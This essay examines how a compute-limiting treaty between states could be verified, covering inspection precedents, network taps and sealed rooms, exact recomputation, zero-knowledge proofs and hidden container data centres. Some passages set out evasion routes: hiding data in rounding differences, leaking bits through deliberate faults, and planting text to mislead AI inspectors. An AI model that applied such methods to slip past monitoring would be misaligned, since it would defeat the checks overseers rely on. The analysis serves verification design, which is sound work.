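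No host has tested these protections against a real accusation. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which runs the inspections, confirms in its *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025) that no member had requested a challenge inspection by July 2025. Members have instead asked for less formal missions in Syria, Ukraine, Britain and elsewhere. A state that requests a challenge inspection may expose an intelligence source, and will look foolish if the inspectors find nothing. OPCW staff cannot start an investigation unless a state asks for one, as the director-general reminded members in a statement of October 2025.

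Some members have not prepared for a quick inspection. By the end of May 2025, 51 had not named an airport or other entry point for inspectors, and 107 had not provided radio frequencies for them to use. A 1998 United States law also lets the president refuse an inspection on national-security grounds, although the Convention contains no such exception.

The obvious way to cheat is to delay, since the host has up to 108 hours after the inspectors reach the country to let them inside the perimeter. Traces of a nerve agent may survive that much cleaning, but a data centre's operator can delete the records of a training run in minutes. The permission to cover electronics and log off computers would also need rewriting for a data centre, because the inspectors would be there to check the computers.

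### What nuclear safeguards let a host withhold

Under the International Atomic Energy Agency's standard safeguards agreement, a state can ask inspectors to read especially sensitive design information on its own premises. The agency then keeps no copy that could be stolen or leaked, provided that the state keeps the documents available for re-examination. The same arrangement would suit data centre floor plans. A host could secretly replace a drawing between visits, but inspectors could detect this if they took home a cryptographic commitment to the original file.

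Centrifuge plants are a closer parallel to a hall of AI chips, since their owners want to keep the machines' design secret. In the early 1980s the agency and several governments agreed that inspectors would do most of their work outside the centrifuge halls. Inspectors can enter the halls a limited number of times a year, at about two hours' notice, to check that the operator has not rearranged the pipes to make highly enriched uranium. This works because re-piping a hall takes much longer than two hours. An operator can change the software on a cluster within that time, so inspectors arriving at short notice would catch a data centre that had moved its cables or chips, but would be much less effective at detecting a switch of programs.

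States can also reject individual inspectors. The agency must then propose someone else, and it can take the matter to its Board if repeated refusals impede inspections. This protects a host from suspected spies, but it also lets the host exclude inspectors it finds too effective. In September 2023 Iran withdrew its approval of several inspectors, about a third of the agency's most experienced group there, according to Grossi. A compute agreement would be more vulnerable to this tactic because it would have fewer qualified inspectors to choose from.

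The Additional Protocol, a voluntary supplement that gives the agency wider access, has its own version of managed access. The host can request it to protect commercial secrets, to prevent the spread of information about making nuclear weapons, or to meet safety or physical protection needs. A government worried about sabotage can therefore hide its guard arrangements from inspectors. But the restrictions must not stop the agency from giving credible assurance that the site has no undeclared nuclear material or activity.

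The United States and China have mainly seen these rules applied to other countries. As recognised nuclear powers, they accept safeguards voluntarily and can keep military sites out of the system. Their long support for safeguards is therefore weak evidence that either would accept similar inspections of its most sensitive data centres.

### A monitor that reports only a verdict

Coe and Vaynman suggest a third-party monitor that would tell the monitoring state only whether the inspected state had complied. In the worked example based on their model, s would then be 0, because better detection would no longer change what either state could gain from a conflict.

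In practice, a third party may reveal more than its verdict. UNSCOM failed to keep Iraq's secrets partly because it borrowed staff who still worked for their own governments. The OPCW avoids this by employing its own inspectors, but they can normally stay for only seven years, so inspectors regularly go home with what they remember. They must still keep the organisation's secrets, but their individual secrecy agreements expire five years after they leave, and a building's layout can stay the same for longer.

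Even loyal staff can't protect files from a capable intelligence service. In April 2018 Dutch officers caught four Russian military intelligence agents in The Hague with a car full of equipment for breaking into the OPCW's wireless network. The OPCW was working at the time on the case of Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy poisoned in England. The Dutch stopped that attempt, but nobody knows how many others have succeeded.

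Governments can also put pressure on the people who give the verdict. In 2002 the United States led a successful campaign to remove the OPCW's first director-general, José Bustani, less than two years into his second term. Washington accused him of mismanagement. Bustani said the real reason was his effort to bring Iraq into the Chemical Weapons Convention, which might have complicated the case for war. An international tribunal later ruled that his dismissal was unlawful, but he did not get his job back. The director of a compute secretariat would be under even more pressure if the secretariat depended on just two governments for its budget.

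A third party therefore reduces the tradeoff but doesn't remove it. It could leak the data it collects, so restricting what inspectors see and keep would still be worthwhile.

### A visit to a data centre

Scher and colleagues expect inspectors to need continuing physical access to the chips until engineers develop tamper-resistant ways to check their use from inside. They list leaks of sensitive information among the drawbacks of their plan. Procedures from the older treaties could reduce those leaks, but some would work much better than others.

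Monitoring a site's gates, as the Americans did at the Votkinsk missile factory, would be a good way to keep track of chips. Inspectors could count the hardware going in and out without seeing the halls, but they could not tell what the chips were doing. Unlike a banned missile, a forbidden model doesn't have to pass through the gates to be useful, because it can be sent out over a cable or used on site.

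Random selective access would let inspectors check inside a hall without seeing everything in it. Suppose a hall has 500 racks, each with 32 H100 chips, and inspectors open 30 racks a month, chosen at random. Suppose also that the host has disabled the monitoring equipment in some of the 500 racks to carry out a secret training run of 10²⁴ operations.

- With 5 altered racks, a single visit has only a 27% chance of finding one. But 160 chips would need about six months to finish the run, and six visits would have an 84% chance.
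- With 50 altered racks, a single visit has a 96% chance. But 1,600 chips could finish in about 18 days, and there is a 40% chance that no visit would fall in that time.

Small violations are hard to find, but they are slow. A large violation may be over before anyone looks, even though it is easy to find. Weekly visits would deal with that timing problem, but inspectors would then see about 96% of the racks at least once a year, compared with about half with monthly visits, which would remove most of the protection that comes from limiting what they see.

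The host could protect the layout better by bringing the chosen servers to an inspection room near the entrance. The INF Treaty offers a precedent. To check the size of an SS-20 missile, inspectors confirmed that an enclosure was empty, waited outside while Soviet staff took the missile apart in it, then measured the pieces. At a data centre, the host might swap a server on the way to the room. Seals with unique patterns, applied when the chips were installed, would make that harder, but they can't show what a server was running an hour earlier.

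Escorts and fixed routes would keep inspectors away from the power and cooling equipment and anything else off the route, but they could also keep inspectors from finding a hidden hall of chips. To check for one, inspectors could compare the building's outside measurements with the rooms they had seen, and ask to look through the door of any space left over. That look would usually be enough to rule out racks of chips without revealing much about what else the room contained.

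Cameras and measuring devices could stay at the site, and inspectors could leave with only an agreed report. This would stop them from taking extra pictures home, but the host could tamper with the equipment between visits. Keeping it in a store with two locks, like the one for the INF detectors, would help prevent this. The host could also review the inspectors' notes before they left, as long as it could not delete evidence of a violation.

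Keeping the records on site creates a bigger problem if relations break down. After Iran reduced access in February 2021, it agreed to leave some of the agency's cameras running, but it kept the recordings and never handed them over. A state that expelled compute inspectors could likewise withhold a year of evidence, or destroy it. The two governments could each hold an encrypted copy that neither could open alone, but the host could then refuse to help open it. A sensible compromise might be to let inspectors take home enough to prove a breach later, such as chip counts and cryptographic commitments, and leave the photographs and floor plans on site.

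How long reports can wait depends on the limit on training runs and the size of the site. If the limit is 10²⁴ operations, which 10,000 H100s could reach in about three days, even a weekly report would arrive too late. A run of 10²⁶ operations would take the same site about 290 days. A report delayed by a month would still leave more than eight months to respond, and would be of little use to an attacker trying to time a strike. A higher limit would let the host keep more of its current activity secret, but it would also allow larger training runs.

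## Checking workloads without revealing them

Inspectors can count chips and measure rooms without learning much about what the chips compute. But judging a training run requires examining the code, the data and perhaps the model itself, which no government or company wants a rival to see. Under several designs, a sealed system would therefore examine this material and release only a verdict.

### What nuclear inspectors tried first

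Warhead inspectors have a similar problem. A warhead's radiation shows whether it is genuine, but a detailed measurement also reveals how it works. An information barrier keeps the measurement inside a sealed instrument. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026) gives two examples. CIVET analyses detector readings with software that both sides develop, on simple hardware that both can inspect, and shows inspectors only a pass or a fail. TRIS uses custom hardware to perform a single operation on a compressed radiation spectrum. Both systems are simple because the host has to trust that the instrument leaks nothing, and the inspector has to trust its result.

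In 2014 Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a test that never records the secret. The inspector has a warhead known to be genuine and wants to check whether a second object is identical. The host secretly loads each neutron detector with a starting count, chosen so that a genuine warhead brings every detector to the same total. If a warhead would add 300 counts at one detector, the host starts that detector at 700, and the inspector reads 1,000. A fake that added 400 would give 1,100, which differs from the expected total by about three times the normal random variation. The inspector randomly chooses which set of loaded detectors to use for each object, so the host can't prepare a special set for a fake.

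In 2016 a team that included Glaser and Goldston tried this with small blocks of aluminium and steel, and could tell different arrangements apart. An MIT experiment in 2019 used another method, based on the energies at which nuclei absorb neutrons. It used molybdenum and tungsten in place of plutonium. Both experiments show that the physics works on simple objects.

A data centre is harder to check this way because its work changes constantly and there is no genuine example to compare it with. The inspected state has to say what the data centre ran, and the monitoring state has to test whether that is true.

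### Tapping the traffic and repeating a sample

Cankaya, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has drafted a design for checking workloads without revealing them. It uses the optical splitters described earlier so that neither state has to trust the other's computers.

1. Network taps copy the traffic entering and leaving a group of servers. They divide it into blocks and compute a cryptographic commitment, or code, for each block, without working out what the block contains.
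2. The taps send only the codes to the monitoring state. An optical splitter gives the inspected state the same codes, which it checks against its own copy of the traffic.
3. The inspected state keeps the original data on site, together with a manifest that says what each stretch of traffic was, such as a reply to a customer or a file download.
4. Later, the monitoring state picks some of the codes at random and asks for the data behind them.
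5. The inspected state feeds that data into a sealed room in the same building. At least three sets of computers there, one trusted by each state and one by a third party, confirm that the data match the codes and then repeat the computation.
6. The computers compare verdicts. If they agree, the room releases the result. If they disagree, nothing comes out and the two states investigate.

The inspected state has to commit to its records in step 2, before it knows which ones the other side will pick in step 4. It can't rewrite a record afterwards, because the new version wouldn't match the original's code. Missing data counts as a failed check.

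Repeating the work of a large model requires powerful chips, and the monitoring state may not trust any that are available. Cankaya proposes giving untrusted chips the inputs but not the output that the inspected state claims. A small, simple computer that the monitoring state does trust holds the claimed output and compares it with the chips' result. A corrupted chip can't fake a match because it doesn't have the claimed output to copy.

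*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, by Cankaya and four others, describes the tap in more detail. Ordinary network traffic contains numbers that computers choose at random, and a cheating operator could hide messages in them. The proposed gateway replaces those numbers with new ones that neither state controls. Each state's device commits to a random number, both then reveal them, and the gateway combines the two. It also holds packets briefly and releases them on a fixed schedule, so their timing carries less information.

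The gateway at the data centre's outer link makes it hard to get the results of a secret run out of the building, but it doesn't prevent the run, and the operator could use the resulting model on site. Cankaya's later design puts taps around groups of a few hundred chips, which is enough for chips that answer users' requests. A training run may need a boundary around the entire cluster, or taps on its much faster internal links. The design therefore suits finished models better than training runs, which the reference agreement would limit.

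Nobody has built the gateway yet. Its designers expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. Cankaya expects governments and companies to accept a full system only if it costs less than 10%, and ideally less than 1%, of the cost of the hardware it monitors.

### How many checks are enough?

If a share p of the records is false, and the monitoring state checks n of them at random, its chance of finding at least one false record is

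P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If 0.1% of workloads are cheating, 1,000 checks have a 63% chance of finding at least one of them, and 3,000 checks have a 95% chance. Cankaya points out that the number of checks needed depends on the share of cheating to be ruled out, not on how much computing the site does.

But a treaty would limit computing by amount, and the same amount is a smaller share of a larger site's work. The table shows how many checks a month would give a 95% chance of catching a hidden run. It uses the earlier rate of about 10²⁵ operations a month for 10,000 H100s, and assumes that every record covers the same amount of computing and that a false record always fails its check.

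| Size of site | Hidden run | Share of the month's work | Checks needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100s | 10²⁴ operations | 10% | 29 |
| 10,000 H100s | 10²² operations | 0.1% | About 3,000 |
| 1,000,000 H100s | 10²⁴ operations | 0.1% | About 3,000 |
| 1,000,000 H100s | 10²² operations | 0.001% | About 300,000 |

A low threshold is therefore expensive at a very large site, and it exposes more of the inspected state's data to the computers in the sealed room.

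Sampling can't find work that left no record. An operator might run a secret job on chips that the manifest lists as idle and send nothing out. Compute accounting is one remedy. Another is to fill the servers' spare memory with random data, which leaves no room for a second job, and demand pieces of it at short notice. A server that had to fetch the data from elsewhere would answer slightly late. As far as Cankaya knows, nobody has yet shown that such a test can tell one server's memory from its neighbour's.

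### Can another computer repeat the work exactly?

The scheme also depends on getting the same answer twice, which is difficult because chips round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the result. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits. If it adds 4 to 1,000, it rounds 1,004 back to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first and then adds the 1,000, it rounds 1,008 to 1,010.

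AI chips add up millions of numbers in an order that depends on the chip, the software and how many requests the chip is handling at once. An honest operator's results may therefore differ slightly from those of the repeated run, and a dishonest operator could hide data in the difference. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O* estimates that about 0.1 bits could be hidden in each token, which is a word or part of one. In the worst case, an operator with 200,000 chips, each producing 2,000 tokens a second, could leak 40 megabits a second, enough to copy out a one-terabyte model in under three days.

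Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, tested whether the differences are random. Cankaya ran the same model ten times on each of seven Nvidia products, and each product's results were identical to the last bit. The H100 and H200 also matched each other, while the A100, A40 and L40S each gave different results. The differences between products were consistent, so a checker who knows the chip, the software, the model and the number of simultaneous requests can predict them.

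Cankaya then wrote software that imitates the chips' rounding on an ordinary processor. In one test on Qwen3-4B, a small Chinese model, the software reproduced all 71 million intermediate values that an A100 had computed. It also matched the model's other main type of calculation on the A100, L40, L40S and H100, with some exceptions. For a very short input on the H100, 37.9% of the values in one step differed, usually only in the last digit or so, because Nvidia's software had switched to a proprietary routine. On the L40, Cankaya's software matched one of Nvidia's software libraries perfectly, but not always the one that most AI programs use.

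Exactness matters most for catching extra work. Cankaya also repeated some computations on a different type of chip without imitating the first one. A false statement about how the operator had compressed the model produced a discrepancy more than 20 times the normal difference between chips, but a false statement about the number of simultaneous requests did not stand out. An operator who can misstate that number can hide undeclared work among the declared requests.

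Checking would take little computing power. Cankaya estimates that rechecking 3,200 sequences a day from a model that uses 100 billion parameters at a time would take three server processors, or at least 30 with the overhead of imitating the chips. In a pessimistic case, with ten times as many sequences and much longer ones, it would take at least 2,750.

These tests cover only Nvidia chips running finished models. Some compressed models did not even give the same answer twice on the same chip, because their software adds numbers in whatever order they arrive. Training software can do this too, although repeatable alternatives exist and Cankaya says leading developers already prefer them. A treaty on training runs would need the same tests done on training.

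### One neutral data centre, or a room in every building

The neutral data centre described earlier would do the same checking at a site that both states build and guard. Harack and colleagues describe two ways of producing the codes beforehand. One uses the confidential computing features already in some leading chips, so it relies on the chipmaker. The other uses new equipment in the network, much like Cankaya's taps. They think states could design, build and install equipment outside the chips in as little as several months of focused work, while new features inside the chips would take several years to spread.

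The scheme could also lock a finished model with two keys, one from each state, until it passed its checks. The inspected state would then have a strong reason to answer questions quickly. But a hostile monitoring state could invent doubts to hold up its rival's most valuable model, sabotaging the rival without attacking the site.

Cankaya's sealed rooms keep everything on the inspected state's premises, so not even encrypted data has to leave. However, every site needs a room secure enough to hold a rival's computers. A single neutral centre would be easier to guard, but secrets from both countries would pass through it, and Harack and colleagues cite a finding that few institutions, if any, can withstand sustained attacks by the most capable states. Disabling that one centre would also stop verification in both countries.

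### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof would remove the need for either kind of facility. The inspected state would repeat the sampled computation itself and prove that it had done so correctly, without its rival's machines handling the data.

The obstacle has been the amount of computation the proofs require. Cankaya cites zkLLM, which took 803 seconds on one A100 to prove a single pass of 2,048 tokens through a model with 13 billion parameters. At that speed, 3,000 proofs a day would occupy 28 chips. If the trend that zkLLM's developers measured continued, a model 100 times larger would need about 280 chips, or only 0.14% of a fleet of 200,000. Nobody has tested the method at anything like that scale, but the computation no longer looks prohibitive for random samples.

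Precision is a bigger problem. These proofs work with whole numbers, so their results differ slightly from those of the original chips. No one has yet worked out how to put Cankaya's exact imitation inside a proof. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) proposes a lighter method that accepts approximately correct outputs. That would catch an operator who ran a completely different model, but it would leave some room for hidden data. Most such proofs also require the inspected state to publish its model's architecture, which a leading laboratory might regard as one of its main secrets.

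A proof also cannot establish that the data came from the chips in question. It shows only that some committed data fit the rule, so the states would still need taps and inspections to tie that data to the hardware.

Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız (2026) prove in *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* that no method can keep the workload secret for every check that depends on something outside the calculation, such as a doctor's judgement or a laboratory experiment. Suppose a company wants to prove that its secret drug molecule passes a series of tests. The company could make up the results, so the checker can't simply trust them. But to order the tests itself, the checker has to submit the molecule, and so learns what it is. The proof holds even if the checking may take much longer than the original calculation, so faster computers won't remove this limit.

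If the laboratory signs its results, the company can prove that it holds genuine signed results without showing them to the checker. But the laboratory still sees the molecule, and everyone has to trust it to sign only real results.

This limit does not affect the reference agreement's main rule, because ordinary calculation can determine whether a run stayed under 10²⁴ operations. It would affect some of the broader rules Cankaya has in mind, such as a ban on using AI for covert influence campaigns, if a person had to read the outputs and judge their purpose. Cankaya suggests having AI inspectors inside the sealed room do this instead. Their judgements would count as ordinary calculation, but a cheating operator could plant text in the data to mislead them.

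| Scheme | What the monitoring state receives | Who handles the original data | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taps and a sealed room | Codes and verdicts | Computers from both states and a third party, inside the inspected state's building | Every site needs a very secure room |
| Neutral data centre | Codes and verdicts | Jointly guarded computers at a separate site | Both states' secrets pass through one place |
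| Zero-knowledge proofs | Codes and proofs | Only the inspected state | Cost, and results that don't match exactly |

### What a verdict can still give away

Data leaks too slow to let someone steal a model may still help an attacker choose targets, because a location takes far less data than a model. Servers can leak data through radio waves, sound and power lines, and Cankaya thinks that holding such leaks below a few kilobits a second is much more realistic than stopping them. At one kilobit a second, a one-terabyte model would take about 250 years to leak. Coordinates accurate to a few hundred metres anywhere on Earth need only 32 bits, which would leak in a thirtieth of a second. Cankaya wants a far stricter standard for the sealed room, where even a few bits could matter. That standard is easier to meet because the room might hold only three racks.

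The verdicts can carry a message. If the monitoring state's computer disagrees with the others, no result comes out, and the monitoring state notices. If that computer is dishonest, it could disagree on purpose to send information. Cankaya counts each such fault as one leaked bit and suggests an agreed limit on faults. One bit per fault may be an underestimate, because the computer can also choose which checks to spoil. There are about 4.5 billion ways to pick three checks out of 3,000, so three faults are enough to send those 32-bit coordinates. Releasing a single verdict for the whole month's checks would reduce the leak to one bit, but the monitoring state would no longer know which record had failed.

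A series of truthful verdicts can also reveal too much if the monitoring state chooses the questions. Harack and colleagues raise this problem for electricity data, where the two states might compare secret maps of the grid and release only answers about undeclared sites. If the monitoring state could ask whether a large power user was in one half of a region, and then keep halving the area, it could locate that user among 1,024 map squares with ten answers. Drawing the samples at random prevents this, but it also stops the monitoring state from following up a suspicion.

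The manifest and the number of codes reveal some of a site's routine, as other regular records do. A rival who guesses what data a code was computed from can also use the code to check the guess. Someone who suspected that a server had loaded a particular published model could compute codes from the same file and look for a match, provided the data was divided into blocks at the same points. Adding a secret random number to each block would prevent this but make the taps slightly more complicated.

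False alarms may expose more than any of these leaks. If 0.1% of honest records fail because of faulty hardware or software, the sampling formula implies a 95% chance of at least one false alarm in 3,000 checks a month. The monitoring state could expect about three a month, the same number it would see if 0.1% of the records were fraudulent. Hardware faults are common at large sites. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O* extrapolates from Meta's training of a model on 16,384 chips and estimates that a cluster of 200,000 would have about 96 unexpected hardware failures a day.

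If every alarm led to a visit, people would enter the building about every ten days, which the system is meant to prevent. A monitoring state could also cause a few faults deliberately to gain access. The states could instead first repeat the check on other machines in the room and send people only if the failure persisted. Cankaya leaves the details to negotiators but warns that they must settle them in advance.

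### Daley's test: filterability

Daley proposes a general standard he calls filterability for such systems. The equipment and the institution running it should separate the answer about compliance from everything else they might learn. The inspected state should also be able to check what the monitors collected, what they kept and whom they told. An inspector's promise to ignore unrelated information they see would not meet this standard.

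Cankaya's design handles collection and disclosure well, because the splitters give the inspected state a copy of every code and verdict that leaves. It is weaker on retention, because no equipment in the data centre can stop the monitoring state from storing the codes and verdicts for years and comparing them with satellite images and intercepted messages. Daley therefore wants limits on how long anyone may keep the records, and tests of how much a system leaks after repeated questions and in combination with other sources.

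There is little evidence yet on how close a real system could come to the standard. Daley mentions recent work on minimal disclosure that measured and reduced leakage in six narrowly defined verification tasks, but he says it does not show that a whole monitoring regime could meet the standard against a hostile state. He calls that possibility a conjecture. The tests of exact recomputation don't settle the question either, because they measured whether a checker could catch false claims, not what the checker might learn.

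Also, only information that passes through the monitoring system can be filtered, and the system itself has to be installed at the site. Cankaya's design requires continuous surveillance of the outer perimeter, the taps' cables, everyone who enters or leaves, and the devices they touch. Inspectors would also examine randomly chosen splitters and other parts. The people doing this work would learn as much about the building as other inspectors do, even if they learned little about the computing.

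That may be an acceptable tradeoff for keeping the model secret at a site like Colossus 2, whose address is public. The owner of a hidden military cluster would gain much less, because the rival would learn that the cluster existed even from a flawless proof that it had trained nothing forbidden, and the people guarding the taps would know where it was.

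## Hiding the hardware, or agreeing not to attack it

A government could admit to having a military cluster but keep its location secret, if the cluster could be monitored from a distance. It could also reveal the location and either ask its rival to promise not to attack or make sure an attack would achieve little. The political scientist Karl Mueller describes similar options in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of essays on the race to build AI that can match people at most tasks. He says states could protect or conceal their AI projects, threaten to retaliate, or offer rivals something better than an attack would bring them.

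### Data centres in shipping containers

Harack and colleagues suggest putting small data centres in ordinary shipping containers, which are common, easy to move and don't need unusual buildings that would give them away. The scheme has five steps.

1. The inspected state brings the container to a facility that both states guard, where engineers from both check the chips and wiring.
2. They seal it and fit sensors that detect tampering.
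3. The inspected state takes it wherever it likes and keeps the location secret.
4. Equipment inside keeps sending evidence about the seal and the chips' work. The messages travel through the inspected state's own network, which hides where they come from.
5. If the container loses contact for longer than the agreement allows, the state has to bring it back for inspection.

The two states need a joint facility because, if they took turns with the container, whichever had it last could alter it after the other's tests.

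The messages might still reveal the location. A fast reply would show that the container was nearby, as in a location check, so the inspected state would have to delay replies. If it held every reply for 100 milliseconds, the monitoring state would learn only that the container was within 15,000 km. The sensors might also reveal the location if they recorded exactly when a distant noise or electrical disturbance reached the container, because the monitoring state could then work out the container's distance from the source. Harack and colleagues suggest shielding, less precise sensors, and analysing the readings only in a sealed system whose code the inspected state has examined. They don't expect any of these to be perfect.

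Repairs are also awkward because opening the container means another trip to the joint facility. At the failure rate given earlier for large clusters, about 96 a day among 200,000 chips, a container with 500 H100s would have a fault about every four days. If half of those faults each disabled an eight-chip server, the container would lose about a sixth of its chips in three months. The owner could pack spare hardware or accept that the container would slow down over time.

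Harack and colleagues call the whole idea highly speculative. They are also unsure whether armed forces would agree to a record of every byte, but they think summary data could still reassure a rival.

A hidden fleet would also make cheating harder to recognise. Suppose an American satellite photographed what looked like a data container in China. A message from a registered container could show that the container existed, but not that it was the one in the picture. To settle the question, China would have to let an inspector read the seal, and would then want to move the container again.

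### Could containers train a large model?

A container with 500 H100s would need about half a megawatt and could reach 10²⁴ operations, the limit in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty, in 58 days. Reaching 10²⁶ operations in the same time would take 100 containers. Twenty parked together would draw 10 megawatts, enough for satellites to find them reliably, so to stay hidden the owner would have to spread the 100 over at least six places and connect them.

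Those connections are the main obstacle, because chips training one model exchange data constantly. Harack and colleagues assume that developers will be able to train large models across many sites with little loss of efficiency, but they intend this as a worst case for verification, not a finding. The traffic between the sites might also help a rival find them.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) point out in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that the data centres used for frontier development are so large, and give off so much heat, that companies can't easily put them underground. Connor Martin's article for the Council on Foreign Relations contrasts data centres with the B-1 bombers that the United States moved out of Britain in October 2026. A container of hardware could be moved as the bombers were, but a whole campus can't, so containers look more suitable for running finished models than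 for training the largest ones.

### India and Pakistan's lists

On 1 January each year for more than three decades, India and Pakistan have exchanged lists giving the latitude and longitude of their nuclear facilities, including reactors, enrichment plants and stores of radioactive material. Under an agreement they signed on 31 December 1988, neither may take part in any action, direct or indirect, aimed at destroying or damaging the other's facilities.

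India and Pakistan first exchanged lists of their nuclear facilities in 1992 and have continued through several crises and a small war in 1999. Neither country publishes its list, and no inspections check that the lists are complete. Each country reportedly left an enrichment plant off its first list.

The agreement faced a harder test in May 2025, when the two countries fought for four days. India struck Pakistani air bases, including one at Sargodha, near the Kirana Hills, where some analysts think Pakistan stores nuclear weapons. India denied rumours that it had hit the hills as well, and the International Atomic Energy Agency said no nuclear facility in Pakistan had leaked radiation. There is no public evidence that either country attacked a listed site, and they exchanged lists again on 1 January 2026.

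India and Pakistan's record shows that enemies can keep giving each other target coordinates without either using them, but it is weaker evidence that their promise not to attack restrained them. Bombing a reactor could have spread radioactive material across the region and provoked a nuclear response, so neither country had much to gain from it. Bombing a data centre would be more tempting, because it would release nothing dangerous and might delay a rival's most important technology. India and Pakistan also decide for themselves what to list, whereas a compute agreement would need inspectors to find anything left off the lists.

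### What the law of war protects

International law already protects some data centres in wartime. The 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions forbids attacks on civilian objects. A building becomes a military objective only if its nature, location, purpose or use makes an effective contribution to military action, and destroying it would bring a definite military advantage at the time. China has joined the protocol, but the United States has not. The United States uses a similar test but also counts some industries that sustain an enemy's war effort as military objectives.

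The protocol has no separate category for dual-use buildings. A data centre that stores hospital records and also runs targeting software can be a lawful target, but the attacker has to consider whether the harm to civilians would be excessive. "Purpose" covers intended future use, so a cluster training a model for the army might be a lawful target before the model is ready. A commercial model that the army might buy one day is a harder case. Lawyers also disagree about whether data counts as an object, so the legal status of a cyberattack that only erases files is unclear.

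Verification records could help either side in such an argument. Evidence that a site did only commercial work would make an attack on it harder to justify, but evidence of regular military work could give an attacker both a reason to strike and a legal case for it. When Iran and Russia claimed that the data centres they struck in 2026 had military uses, outsiders had little evidence to check those claims against.

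The protocol gives extra protection to dams, dykes and nuclear power stations, because damaging them could release floodwater or radiation. Darya Dolzikova discusses special legal protection for all nuclear facilities under safeguards in her RUSI article on Iran. This would give countries another reason to cooperate with inspectors, but she acknowledges that it would also limit the use of force against a country about to build a bomb. The International Atomic Energy Agency's General Conference can pass resolutions about attacks on nuclear sites, but they are not binding.

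A compute treaty could likewise protect every registered site whose owner was following the rules. Scher and colleagues' draft would let members attack a suspected violator as a last resort. A treaty could include both rules if a site lost its protection once inspectors confirmed a violation. But a government that wanted to attack would then have a strong motive to pressure the inspectors into finding a violation.

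### What would make a promise credible?

In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, RAND researcher Mazarr proposes that the United States and China formally commit not to attack each other's AI development. He concedes that the two countries trust each other too little for promises alone to be enough. He sees such promises as a basis for further steps, such as cooperating against terrorists who might use AI to make biological weapons.

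The effect of a pledge not to attack depends largely on whether the victim could prove who broke it. Kreps and colleagues note that a large missile strike would be obvious, but a cyberattack, sabotage or an assassination might stay secret. A pledge would therefore do more to prevent missile strikes than cyberattacks. It could ban the use of malware against registered sites but probably not its development, since neither government would let the other inspect its cyber weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja say that preparing to disrupt rivals' technology is part of a military cyber command's job even when the stakes are low.

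Reciprocity would help if both countries had similar amounts to lose, because an attack on one country's registered sites could bring an attack on the other's. Protecting only registered sites would also give governments a reason to declare them. But the owner of a well-hidden cluster would be giving up secrecy for a promise not to attack, and could not regain that secrecy if the promise were broken.

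### Missiles on land and at sea

The United States and Russia also shared the locations of important weapons. New START, the last treaty to limit their long-range nuclear forces, took effect in 2011 and expired in February 2026. It required them to exchange data twice a year on their missiles, bombers and submarines, including where they were based, and it allowed each country up to 18 inspections a year.

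Both countries could accept this because either could still retaliate from its submarines after losing every missile on land. Inspectors could check submarines in port, but the treaty didn't require either navy to say where its submarines were at sea. The container scheme is similar in that the hardware is inspected in a known place and then hidden.

Russia eventually refused inspections, even though it had submarines in reserve. Russia and the United States had paused inspections in 2020 because of the pandemic, and the United States wanted to resume them. In February 2023, after Ukrainian drones had attacked Russian bomber bases, President Putin accused the West of helping with the attacks and then asking to inspect such sites. He suspended Russia's participation in the treaty, and both countries later stopped sharing most of the data. Putin may have had other motives, but the episode suggests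 that countries with a hidden reserve accept exposure more readily in peacetime than during a war.

In a compute agreement, the hidden reserve could be the chips that run finished models, as in Harack and colleagues' plan to keep only development at known sites. The agreement would limit the hidden containers to certain kinds of work. Because the same chips can also train models, the arrangement works only if the containers can be monitored remotely, which nobody has yet shown to be possible.

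### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

A more ambitious argument is that the vulnerability of AI projects could itself keep the peace. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, made it in 2025 with former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, now Meta's AI chief. They call this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM.

Their argument starts from the fear that a state that alone had superintelligence might invent weapons no rival could resist, or might lose control of the AI. Rivals would sabotage the project before either could happen, first by covertly interfering with training, then perhaps by open cyberattacks and finally by physical attacks on data centres. A state that expected sabotage would have less reason to start such a project.

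Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want governments to make the threat more predictable. They recommend explaining in advance how sabotage might escalate, building data centres far from cities, and giving rivals enough information to distinguish a dangerous project from an ordinary online service. Hendrycks and Khoja add that states should avoid protecting their projects in ways that rivals might see as a drastic escalation.

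If this theory is right, some of the targeting intelligence in a compute register is useful to both sides. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) argues that a system based on threats of sabotage would be stable only if each country could see enough of the other's work and could disrupt it, and that states could deliberately increase both abilities. A register would immediately let each country see more of the other's work, and consolidating chips, as the draft treaty requires, would make that work easier to disrupt.

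MAIM's name recalls mutual assured destruction, but nuclear deterrence relies on retaliation after an attack, while under MAIM the attack comes first, to stop a project from finishing. Hendrycks and Khoja accept this difference and compare MAIM with American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. That comparison also shows a weakness, because the strikes on Iran left the attackers with less of the visibility that a continuing threat of sabotage would need.

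### When would a state attack?

Hendrycks has suggested setting the threshold for sabotage at the point where a large fleet of AI systems does AI research with no people involved. David Abecassis, who also helped write the draft treaty, argues in MIRI's *Refining MAIM* that this threshold comes too late and would be hard to recognise. AI is taking over research gradually, so a state could keep advancing in steps too small to justify an attack.

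Abecassis also finds the plan for gaining transparency circular. Its supporters hope that the threat of sabotage will persuade a rival to admit inspectors. But the threat isn't convincing if the state making it can't see forbidden work without inspectors. He would set the threshold much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres, which outsiders can monitor.

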